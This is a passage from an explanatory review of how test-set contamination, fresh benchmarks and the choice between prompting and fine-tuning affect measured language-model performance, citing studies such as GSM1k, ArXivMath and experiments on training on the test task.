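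When they followed this rule, leaks had a large effect. A model with 774 million weights correctly answered 49.2% of the questions left out of its training data, 64.8% of those it had seen four times and 96.1% of those it had seen 144 times. Longer training reduced the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when training was twice as long as the rule recommends, but had no detectable effect when training was 15 times as long.

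Bordt and colleagues traced this to forgetting. In another experiment, they inserted all the copies early in training and then continued with five times the recommended amount of clean text, after which even 144 copies made no detectable difference. They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised the model's scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain had disappeared. Many recent models are trained for long enough to forget in this way. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times the recommended amount of text.

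The forgetting may not be complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions and found that 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training.

*The Contamination Paradox* (2025) tries to explain why leaks have large effects in some studies and almost none in others. It proposes that memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of weights) and its incentive (how much memorising the test reduces the training loss). The incentive depends on the dose, which is the test's share of the training data. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a single copy of 10,000 questions made up 0.003% of the training data for the 774-million-weight model, or about 0.5 million of 15.5 billion word fragments. Ten times as much training text would reduce the dose to 0.0003%.

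These results are reassuring about a test set that leaked onto a few web pages and entered the pre-training data early, but less so about data from the end of training, because little new text follows it. The ZebraLogic copies, for example, were in Olmo 3's final training stage. Bordt and colleagues also found that models overfit most to examples that recur throughout training, as solutions to a common exercise such as flattening a list probably do. Their experiments used exact copies and measured only the effect on the copied questions, so they don't show whether the benefit of practising a type of task also fades.

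### Publishing overlaps and planting test items

Outsiders can rarely run these searches because most developers keep their training data private. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, reviewed 30 models and found usable information about overlap for nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these, and had published overlap statistics and explained their methods for the other five. They obtained information about three more models by contacting developers. Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports a score on a public test should also publish overlap statistics, the training data or both.

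Developers still seem to report contamination analyses only rarely. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% included no such analysis. The three releases that included one were all models with downloadable weights.

Without the training data, researchers have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, and different methods can give different results. Earlier studies flagged all seven models they tested as contaminated on the translation benchmark Flores. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared each model's performance on the original items and on paraphrases, and their method flagged only 1.2% of the combinations of model and language.

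Published statistics would settle some of these disputes, but the choice of statistic matters. A developer could truthfully report almost no 13-word overlap with MBPP and still have trained on a semantic duplicate of every problem. Releasing the training data is more useful because other people can then search it with better methods, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with the data for Olmo 3.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct contaminated scores. A developer would plant some test items in the training data, each a known number of times. Because the developer knows the model was trained on these items, it can use them to calibrate a detector that estimates the probability that the model has memorised an item, based on how well the model predicts the item's text.

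For each test item $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. Let $p_i$ be the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and $q_i$ the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without seeing it there. Comparing the model with another language model gives an estimate of $q_i$. The corrected score is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\,\right].$$

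If $p_i = 0.9$ and $q_i = 0.4$, a correct answer to item $i$ counts for $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.46$ of a point.

Wei, Li and colleagues tested this correction on the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained with and without planted test items, so the uncontaminated score is known. They simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. When the model had been trained on each leaked item 64 or 256 times, the correction reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 1.8. When it had been trained on each leaked item once, the correction raised the error slightly, from 1.8 points to 2.3. In the hardest case, where the leaked items were also the most difficult, the correction reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4.

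Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the memorisation detector, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked too, so a developer wouldn't need to plant items from every benchmark. Estimating $q_i$ took several hundred items. The simulations covered only exact copies. The method also treats any improvement on items that didn't leak as real generalisation, so it would not remove a gain like the 20 points on the other half of MuSR.

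## Comparisons between old tests and tests written after training

A model cannot have trained on a test written after its developers collected its training data. Outsiders can therefore look for the effects of exposure to older tests without seeing the data, by comparing the model's scores on comparable tests written before and after the collection date. If exposure inflates scores, the model should do better on the older tests. But it would also do better if the older tests were easier, so this method depends on matching the difficulty.

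### Datasets from before and after a model's training data

Li and Flanigan made this comparison with 12 models and 16 classification datasets. Five of the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and the other seven, including OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA, had open weights. The datasets ranged from RTE, which dates from 2009, to three from 2023. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

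For each pair, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from giving every item the dataset's most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the earlier datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot. Li and Flanigan also asked the models to write examples of each task and treated success as a sign of exposure. Of the 56 later pairs, 51 showed no such sign, and the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of those 51.

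To control for difficulty, they left out tasks known to be hard for language models and checked how well fine-tuned models did on the rest. A dataset's release year explained only 0.1% of the variation in fine-tuned accuracy. However, fine-tuning teaches a model what the labels mean, and a prompt may not. The later datasets cover subjects such as legal wills, metaphors in news headlines and statements from the US central bank. These may be much harder than film reviews for a prompted model, even if they aren't for a fine-tuned one.

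The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 56 later pairs come from seven datasets, two of which are versions of the same one. The models are related too, since Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and OpenAI's five are successive releases. Half of the later pairs involve the four models with the oldest training data, and older models were generally weaker. To deal with this last problem, Li and Flanigan also compared each model's results on earlier datasets with its own results on later ones, and the difference remained statistically significant.

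The high scores of OpenAI's later models might come from instruction tuning rather than task contamination. Li and Flanigan rejected this explanation because scores rose from davinci-001 to davinci-002 on datasets from before 2021 but fell on newer ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have helped with both. But instruction tuning that included familiar types of task, such as sentiment and inference, could produce this pattern without exposure to the datasets themselves. That would still be task contamination by Li and Flanigan's definition, so the two explanations partly overlap.

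The fine-tuning data for Alpaca and Vicuna are public, so they can be searched for examples of the test tasks. A search found 33 examples of the RTE task in Vicuna's data, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE. But Alpaca's largest gain over LLaMA, 24.2 points, was on a dataset called CREPE, and the search found no examples of that task in Alpaca's data. Either fine-tuning can raise a score a lot without examples of the task, or the search missed them.

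Li and Flanigan's last test used Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns an English question into a database query. They left the names of the database's tables and columns out of the prompt and counted how often a model's query matched the benchmark's query exactly. Models with more exact matches also got more queries right when the prompt included the names, with a correlation of 0.88. Exact matches are good evidence that a model saw the benchmark in training, although some names are easy to guess (a table of singers is probably called "singer"). The correlation is weaker evidence that this exposure raised accuracy, because newer models were also more capable, so anything that increased from one release to the next would correlate with accuracy. Li and Flanigan acknowledged that they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from contamination.

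All 12 models came out between 2020 and 2023. Their near-baseline scores on new datasets are a reason to doubt zero-shot results from that period, but they don't describe current systems.

### New school maths problems

Researchers can control difficulty better by creating the new test themselves. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a specified number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They also discarded problems to make the sizes of the answers match GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 of the 2,108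 drafts make up GSM1k.

People could hardly tell the new GSM1k problems from the GSM8K ones. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new problems may be slightly easier. GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K, scored almost the same on both sets. But it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference.

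Zhang, Da and colleagues tested each model on both sets with five demonstrations from GSM8K's training set. These are some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
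| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The standard error of each change is between one and two points, so drops of six points or more are very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, whatever their size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

Even the models with the largest drops kept most of their scores. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which is about nine-tenths of its success rate on GSM8K. Memorising GSM8K's test answers can't explain that, so these models had learned something that carried over to problems they hadn't seen.

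Zhang, Da and colleagues thought it most likely that strong models showed no gap because they had learned arithmetic well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they had seen the old ones. Another possible explanation is that their developers were more careful to keep test problems out of the training data. But Zhang, Da and colleagues pointed out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap, and its developer probably didn't take special care with the data for that model alone. GPT-4o's result also has a simpler explanation, since it solved 93% of the new problems and could gain at most seven points by memorising old ones.

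Leaked test items probably cause only part of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points although the model assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can tune a model to GSM8K without training on its test items, either by training on similar problems or by choosing the version that scores best on the benchmark.

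The drop in a model's score from GSM8K to GSM1k measures only the benefit of training that is specific to GSM8K. Training on thousands of other school maths problems would raise both scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model's performance depends on training with this kind of problem in general.

### Gaps in newer models

Some later models still had an advantage on old tests. *MathArena* (2025) compares results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20%.

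*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports similar gaps for coding agents. Its benchmark, MaxxBench, consists of 89 tasks from an existing software benchmark with altered requirements or starting code, such as a new requirement that filenames be lowercase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so exposure to the original tasks may not explain the whole drop.

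The same paper has more direct evidence about some base models. Its researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, and would have scored 17.2% if every leaked problem counted as wrong. The lower figure is too harsh, because the model could probably solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. A matched set of new problems like GSM1k would give a better estimate.

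### A benchmark with new questions every month

A test stops being new once its questions become public, so some researchers replace theirs regularly. MathArena began with competition problems and now draws its questions from recent research papers. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how they make ArXivMath, one of MathArena's benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of new papers on the preprint server arXiv and rejects about 95% of them. It then tries to extract one question with a definite answer from each remaining paper, and checks that the question doesn't reveal the answer. Finally, a person reviews the questions. Each edition takes about $100 of model use and a day of human work, and the researchers retire it after three months.

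The models can use mathematical software but not the internet, so they can't look up the source papers. These are the scores of five models on the three latest editions:

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
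| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that exposure has little effect on these scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 18.5 points between September and October, while no other model in the table lost more than 7. Earlier exposure could explain the drop, but so could chance. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two editions is about 10 points for a model at this level.

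It is also becoming harder to use dates to show that a test is newer than a model's training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that the training data of some leading models run to June 2026, so only a few months of tests are certain to be newer. The review found no stated cut-off date for models from some companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops Kimi. A tester can be sure that a test is new to one of these models only if the test appeared after the model's release.

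Developers can still train on this type of question even if the questions are renewed. Dekoninck and colleagues showed this by using their own method to generate almost 6,000 questions from older papers. They had a larger model answer the questions and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on its answers. The small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 on a version of BrokenArXiv, a companion benchmark that tests whether models recognise false mathematical claims. These gains are real generalisation to new items, but they come from practice with the same type of task.

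### Easy questions and close variants

Models that can answer research questions still make mistakes on much easier ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 newly written questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image.

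Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models zero-shot, without tools, and gave them six attempts at each question. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The questions were new, so memorised answers can't explain these scores.

The researchers also measured how often a model would get every question in a family right four times in a row. If a model answers question $j$ correctly on $c_j$ of its six attempts, its score for the family is

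$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Each fraction is the probability that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct. This measure is severe. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 has a single-try accuracy of 96% on the family but a consistency score of one third.

The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.9% at least once in four tries, so it got nearly the same questions wrong every time.

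When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family of questions, the mistakes were usually all on one question, whereas a model that lacked the skill should fail several. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, and the other three questions caused few errors. The models generalise well to close variants, but a small change can still produce a question that most of them get wrong.

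Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle whose details the researchers had changed. A model would make the second mistake if it recognised the original puzzle and overlooked the changes. These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the errors.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models got it wrong at least once, so the questions aren't a fair sample of easy ones, and the results probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. The results also don't show that people are more reliable, because people got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try, and the researchers didn't test them on repeats or variants.

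### Research problems that AI solved in 2026

An open research problem is the clearest case of a new item, because a model has no published answer to copy. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where this function equals zero. Claude didn't manage that, but it proved the new result in the attempt. A version of the proof written in the formal language Lean passed an automatic check. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean proof of the hypothesis itself, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge reported in November.

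In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions.

Test contamination can't explain results like these, but it is harder to say how much of the method was new. Anthropic had two mathematicians examine how Claude's result related to earlier work, and described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The origins of the Navier–Stokes proof are disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and a colleague were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI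 denies the allegations.

Announcements of solved problems also don't show how often models fail, since companies have little reason to publicise failures. ArXivMath gives a better idea of the success rate. Of its 57 questions for August, 25 came from papers that had resolved an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5%, missing about two questions, so it must have answered at least about 23 of those 25 correctly. This is easier than writing a proof, because the model only has to give a final answer and someone has already chosen a problem that has one.

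These successes are strong evidence that models can generalise to new problems, including ones that no person had solved, but not evidence that they can generalise to a new type of task. This type of task is not new to them, because mathematical papers and textbooks are full of theorems with proofs, and developers can turn these into as many practice problems as they like.

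## Experiments that compare prompted models with fine-tuned ones

Brown and colleagues chose to prompt GPT-3 partly because they expected fine-tuned models to exploit spurious patterns in their narrow training data. They didn't fine-tune GPT-3 to check. Other researchers have since compared the two methods directly, and some recommend fine-tuning models before a test because released models have already had very different amounts of training on the tasks.

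### Question answering on unfamiliar sources

If prompting avoids spurious patterns, a prompted model's performance should drop less than a fine-tuned model's when the test data come from a new source. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested this with more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They fine-tuned most of the models on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave others SQuAD demonstrations in the prompt and tested some zero-shot. They then ran the models on 15 other datasets, with passages from news articles, Amazon reviews, medical articles, film plots and other sources.

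Almost every model did worse on the other datasets. Models that do well on SQuAD also tend to do well elsewhere, so Awadalla and colleagues compared models with equal SQuAD scores. The fully fine-tuned models lay close to a single curve, whatever their design. Let $b(s)$ be the average score on the other datasets that this curve predicts for a model scoring $s$ on SQuAD. If a model actually averages $o$ on those datasets, its effective robustness is

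$$o - b(s).$$

Suppose fine-tuned models that score 70 on SQuAD usually average 50 elsewhere. A prompted model that scores 70 on SQuAD and averages 58 elsewhere then has an effective robustness of 8 points. (These numbers are invented.)

Both zero-shot and few-shot prompted models lay well above the curve. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024, GPT models with over a billion weights got better at SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. Brown and colleagues' argument would predict both results.

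However, a more robust model in this sense isn't necessarily better on new data. The model with the highest SQuAD score was fine-tuned. It beat the best few-shot model by over 10 points on SQuAD and did about as well as that model on the other datasets. Fine-tuning had given it an advantage on SQuAD that it lost when the source changed. A zero-shot model never had that advantage, so its score had less far to fall.

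The pattern also had exceptions. On new questions about Wikipedia passages, all the models scored about as well as they had on SQuAD. On SearchQA, a set of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results as the passages, most prompted models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones.

### How model size distorted the comparison

Early comparisons mostly set very large prompted models against much smaller fine-tuned ones. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) cite a study by Si and colleagues that compared prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller. GPT-3 generalised better to new data, but its size could have been the reason. Mosbach and colleagues raise the same objection to a study by Awadalla and colleagues, whose prompted models had up to 175 billion weights but which, by Mosbach and colleagues' account,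 analysed the effect of size in fine-tuned models only up to 1.5 billion.

Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of one model, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pre-trained on the same text. Each model got 16 labelled examples, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as data for 40 passes of fine-tuning. Both the prompted and fine-tuned versions answered by giving a higher probability to "Yes" or "No". The researchers repeated this with ten random sets of examples.

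The examples came from RTE or MNLI, where a model judges whether one text implies another. The test on changed data was HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For instance, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" contains every word of "The actor encouraged the lawyer" but doesn't imply it. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points:

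| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 30 billion | −11 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 30 billion | +2 | +3 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

At equal sizes, fine-tuning did much better than prompting at 6.7 and 13 billion weights and about as well at 30 billion, although comparing only the models in the top row would make prompting look better at generalising. Mosbach and colleagues found similar results with Pythia, another family of models, in which fine-tuning did significantly better on HANS at most sizes.

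The smallest fine-tuned models failed on HANS, while the larger ones often did as well on it as on the data they had trained on. Brown and colleagues had argued the opposite, that larger models would be more likely to exploit spurious patterns. Using up to 128 examples improved the larger models' results further.

Some of Mosbach and colleagues' results are more favourable to fine-tuning than those in the table. A model changes throughout fine-tuning, so researchers have to choose which saved version to test. For several charts, Mosbach's team chose the version that did best on HANS itself, which is the kind of tuning that Perez and colleagues objected to in few-shot prompting. When the team chose by accuracy on the original task, as in the table, only the largest models did well. The team also found that 50 labelled HANS examples were enough to identify a good version, but a researcher who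 doesn't know how the data will change won't have those examples.

The experiment is also only a partial test of Brown and colleagues' argument, which was about fine-tuning on thousands of examples. A spurious pattern is hard to detect in 16 examples, whether they are in a prompt or a training set. Mosbach and colleagues do cite Bandel and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT-style models on a whole dataset and found that the models could do well on HANS if trained for long enough.

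### A language that no model had seen

RTE and MNLI have been on the web for years, so a model may have been trained on them before it is prompted or fine-tuned for a test. Ghosh, Das and colleagues avoided this problem in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) by inventing languages, each made up of strings of symbols, such as digits, that follow a set of grammar rules. They gave 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same example strings either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, with no instruction.

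They then measured how well a model could separate new valid strings from strings with a single edit that broke the rules. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the model gives a random valid string a better score than a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when the number of examples was equal, although prompting came close in a few.

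Ghosh and colleagues next changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new languages without further training. Fine-tuning, which had done better on the original language, now did about as well as prompting, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. So fine-tuning had taught the models more about the original language, but this neither helped nor hurt them on the new ones.

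Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the symbols used in the strings. In tests of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, prompting worked worst when the strings were made of word fragments that are rare in pre-training text, even though the grammar was the same. The model's ability to learn from its prompt thus depended partly on how familiar the symbols were.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to unequal comparisons. Some studies compared models of different sizes or gave one method more examples, and some fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data. But the results also depend on the kind of test. When they repeated the comparison with MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better to changed data, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

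### Reversed facts and syllogisms

Prompting has a clearer advantage when a model has to draw conclusions from new facts. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports an experiment in which a small version of GPT-3 was fine-tuned on facts about fictional people stated in one direction, such as a name followed by a description. The model scored 0% when it had to produce the facts in the other direction. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

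Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the prompted version harder by putting the whole collection of facts in the prompt. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash choose the right name from four options. The prompted model was almost always right, while the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, although guessing would give 25%. During fine-tuning, some names had come at the end of a sentence and others only at the beginning. The fine-tuned model had learned a spurious pattern, much as Brown and colleagues feared, and always chose a name it had seen at the end, whatever the description said.

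Lampinen and colleagues used invented words in their other tests so that the model couldn't know the answers from pre-training. The model had to conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. It also had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on both, though its lead on the reversed comparisons was smaller than in the test with fictional people.

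A larger test used 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the answers could also be inferred from other facts in the documents. Prompting still did better overall. But when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, both the prompted and fine-tuned models struggled to infer its other properties.

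Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training facts, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than prompting. So a fine-tuned model can make these inferences if its training data spell out enough of them. They tested only one model, but other researchers had already found the basic difference between prompting and fine-tuning in several models.

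These results favour putting facts in the prompt, which a zero-shot knowledge test doesn't do. To answer a history question from MMLU, a model has to use facts stored in its weights, so it may have the same difficulty as Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Pre-training usually presents a well-known fact in many forms, as the expanded data did, so the difficulty should be smaller for well-known facts than for rare ones.

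### Shortcuts in prompted models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also looked for shortcuts in prompted models, but didn't compare them with fine-tuned ones. They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4, on 3,000 MNLI items and altered versions of them. In one version, they added a phrase that is always true, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the second sentence. This doesn't change the right answer, but it adds a negation, which often goes with contradiction in this kind of dataset.

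The experiments also used HANS items in which the second sentence is a complete clause from the first. For example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" contains "the student waited" but doesn't imply it. The few-shot prompts had three demonstrations from MNLI.

| Model | Prompt | Ordinary MNLI items | With a negation added | Clause that isn't implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
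| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 85.6% | 54.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | Few-shot | 83.9% | 49.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemini Pro | Zero-shot | 76.2% | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini Pro | Few-shot | 77.9% | 45.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Zero-shot | 56.7% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Few-shot | 61.7% | 50.0% | 9.3% |

The added negation lowered GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy by 31 points. Demonstrations improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on ordinary items but made it much worse on the unimplied clauses. Having the models write out their reasoning often reduced these losses, and combining it with demonstrations raised GPT-4's accuracy on the negation items to 67.3%.

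Some of these errors don't come from shortcuts. With demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 got 99.6% of the implied clauses right but only 1.6% of the others, so it was answering "yes" to almost everything. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar bias towards one label in GPT-3 and corrected for it. The negation items are also slightly unfair, because a careful reader might hesitate to say that a passage about the Old Testament implies anything about green and red.

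Other studies report the same problem with different cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4o answered 80.5% of questions about ordinary images correctly, but only 42.9% when the images contained misleading cues. Warning the model about such cues in the prompt raised the second figure to 58.1%. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models rely on associations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. It connects these associations to FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data, but can't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 were trained on it.

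That last result suggests that a prompted model can pick up the same shortcuts as a fine-tuned one if its developer has already fine-tuned it on benchmark data with the same flaws. None of these three studies covers the reasoning models that developers release now, but Kelly and colleagues' tests with altered versions of well-known puzzles suggest that current models still occasionally take such shortcuts.

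### Fine-tuning a model that can already do the task

Fine-tuning can make a strong model worse on new data. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) showed this for language models that grade other models' answers, a method many researchers now use. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, they fine-tuned two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, to score answers from 1 to 5. The training data came from a collection of 100,000 graded answers. Their two tests were RECON, which was built by the same method as the training data, and FLASK, which has scores from human graders.

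The table gives the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Model | RECON, zero-shot | RECON, fine-tuned | FLASK, zero-shot | FLASK, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning improved both models on data like the fine-tuning data. On FLASK it helped the small model and hurt the large one, and the correlations followed the same pattern in Spanish and Basque. The large model gave more answers the top score of 5 after each pass through the training data. The small model's scores in English correlated better with the human scores after fine-tuning, but were further from them on average.

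This is compatible with Mosbach and colleagues' finding that larger models benefited most from fine-tuning, because they tested base models that did poorly when prompted. With 16 demonstrations, the 30-billion-weight OPT model averaged only 61.7% on RTE, where guessing gets about 50%. Latxa 70B could already grade answers fairly well, so training it on one narrow collection could do more harm. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the difference between their two models.

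In these comparisons, whether prompted models avoid spurious patterns better than fine-tuned ones depends on the model's size, how well it can do the task before fine-tuning, and whether the necessary facts are in its prompt. The comparisons don't support a general rule that prompting is better in this respect.

### Practice at the test task

Another problem with prompting is that models may have had different amounts of training on the task, depending on what each developer put in the training data. Researchers largely avoided this when they fine-tuned every model on the same training set.

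Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much training on the test task affects scores. They use the term for any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks to shape training, even if the training data contains no test items or semantic duplicates of them. For example, a developer might add instructions and answers to the pre-training text, rewrite some of it as questions, or choose between collections of text by comparing benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but they argue that it makes scores hard to compare.

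They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and on the school maths problems of GSM8K, using five demonstrations. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

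$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy.
- $C$ is its pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The researchers estimated this as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text.
- $c$ is the value of $\log C$ at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing.
- $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises with $\log C$ after that point.
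- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- $\theta$ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- $\varepsilon$ is the remaining random variation.

For example, take base-10 logarithms and suppose that $c$ is 22 and $\alpha$ is 15 percentage points. An older model trained with $10^{23}$ operations would score 25 + 15 = 40% on MMLU. If $\theta$ is 7 points, a newer model trained with the same compute would score 47%.

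The value of $\theta$ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. Judging by these scores, developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

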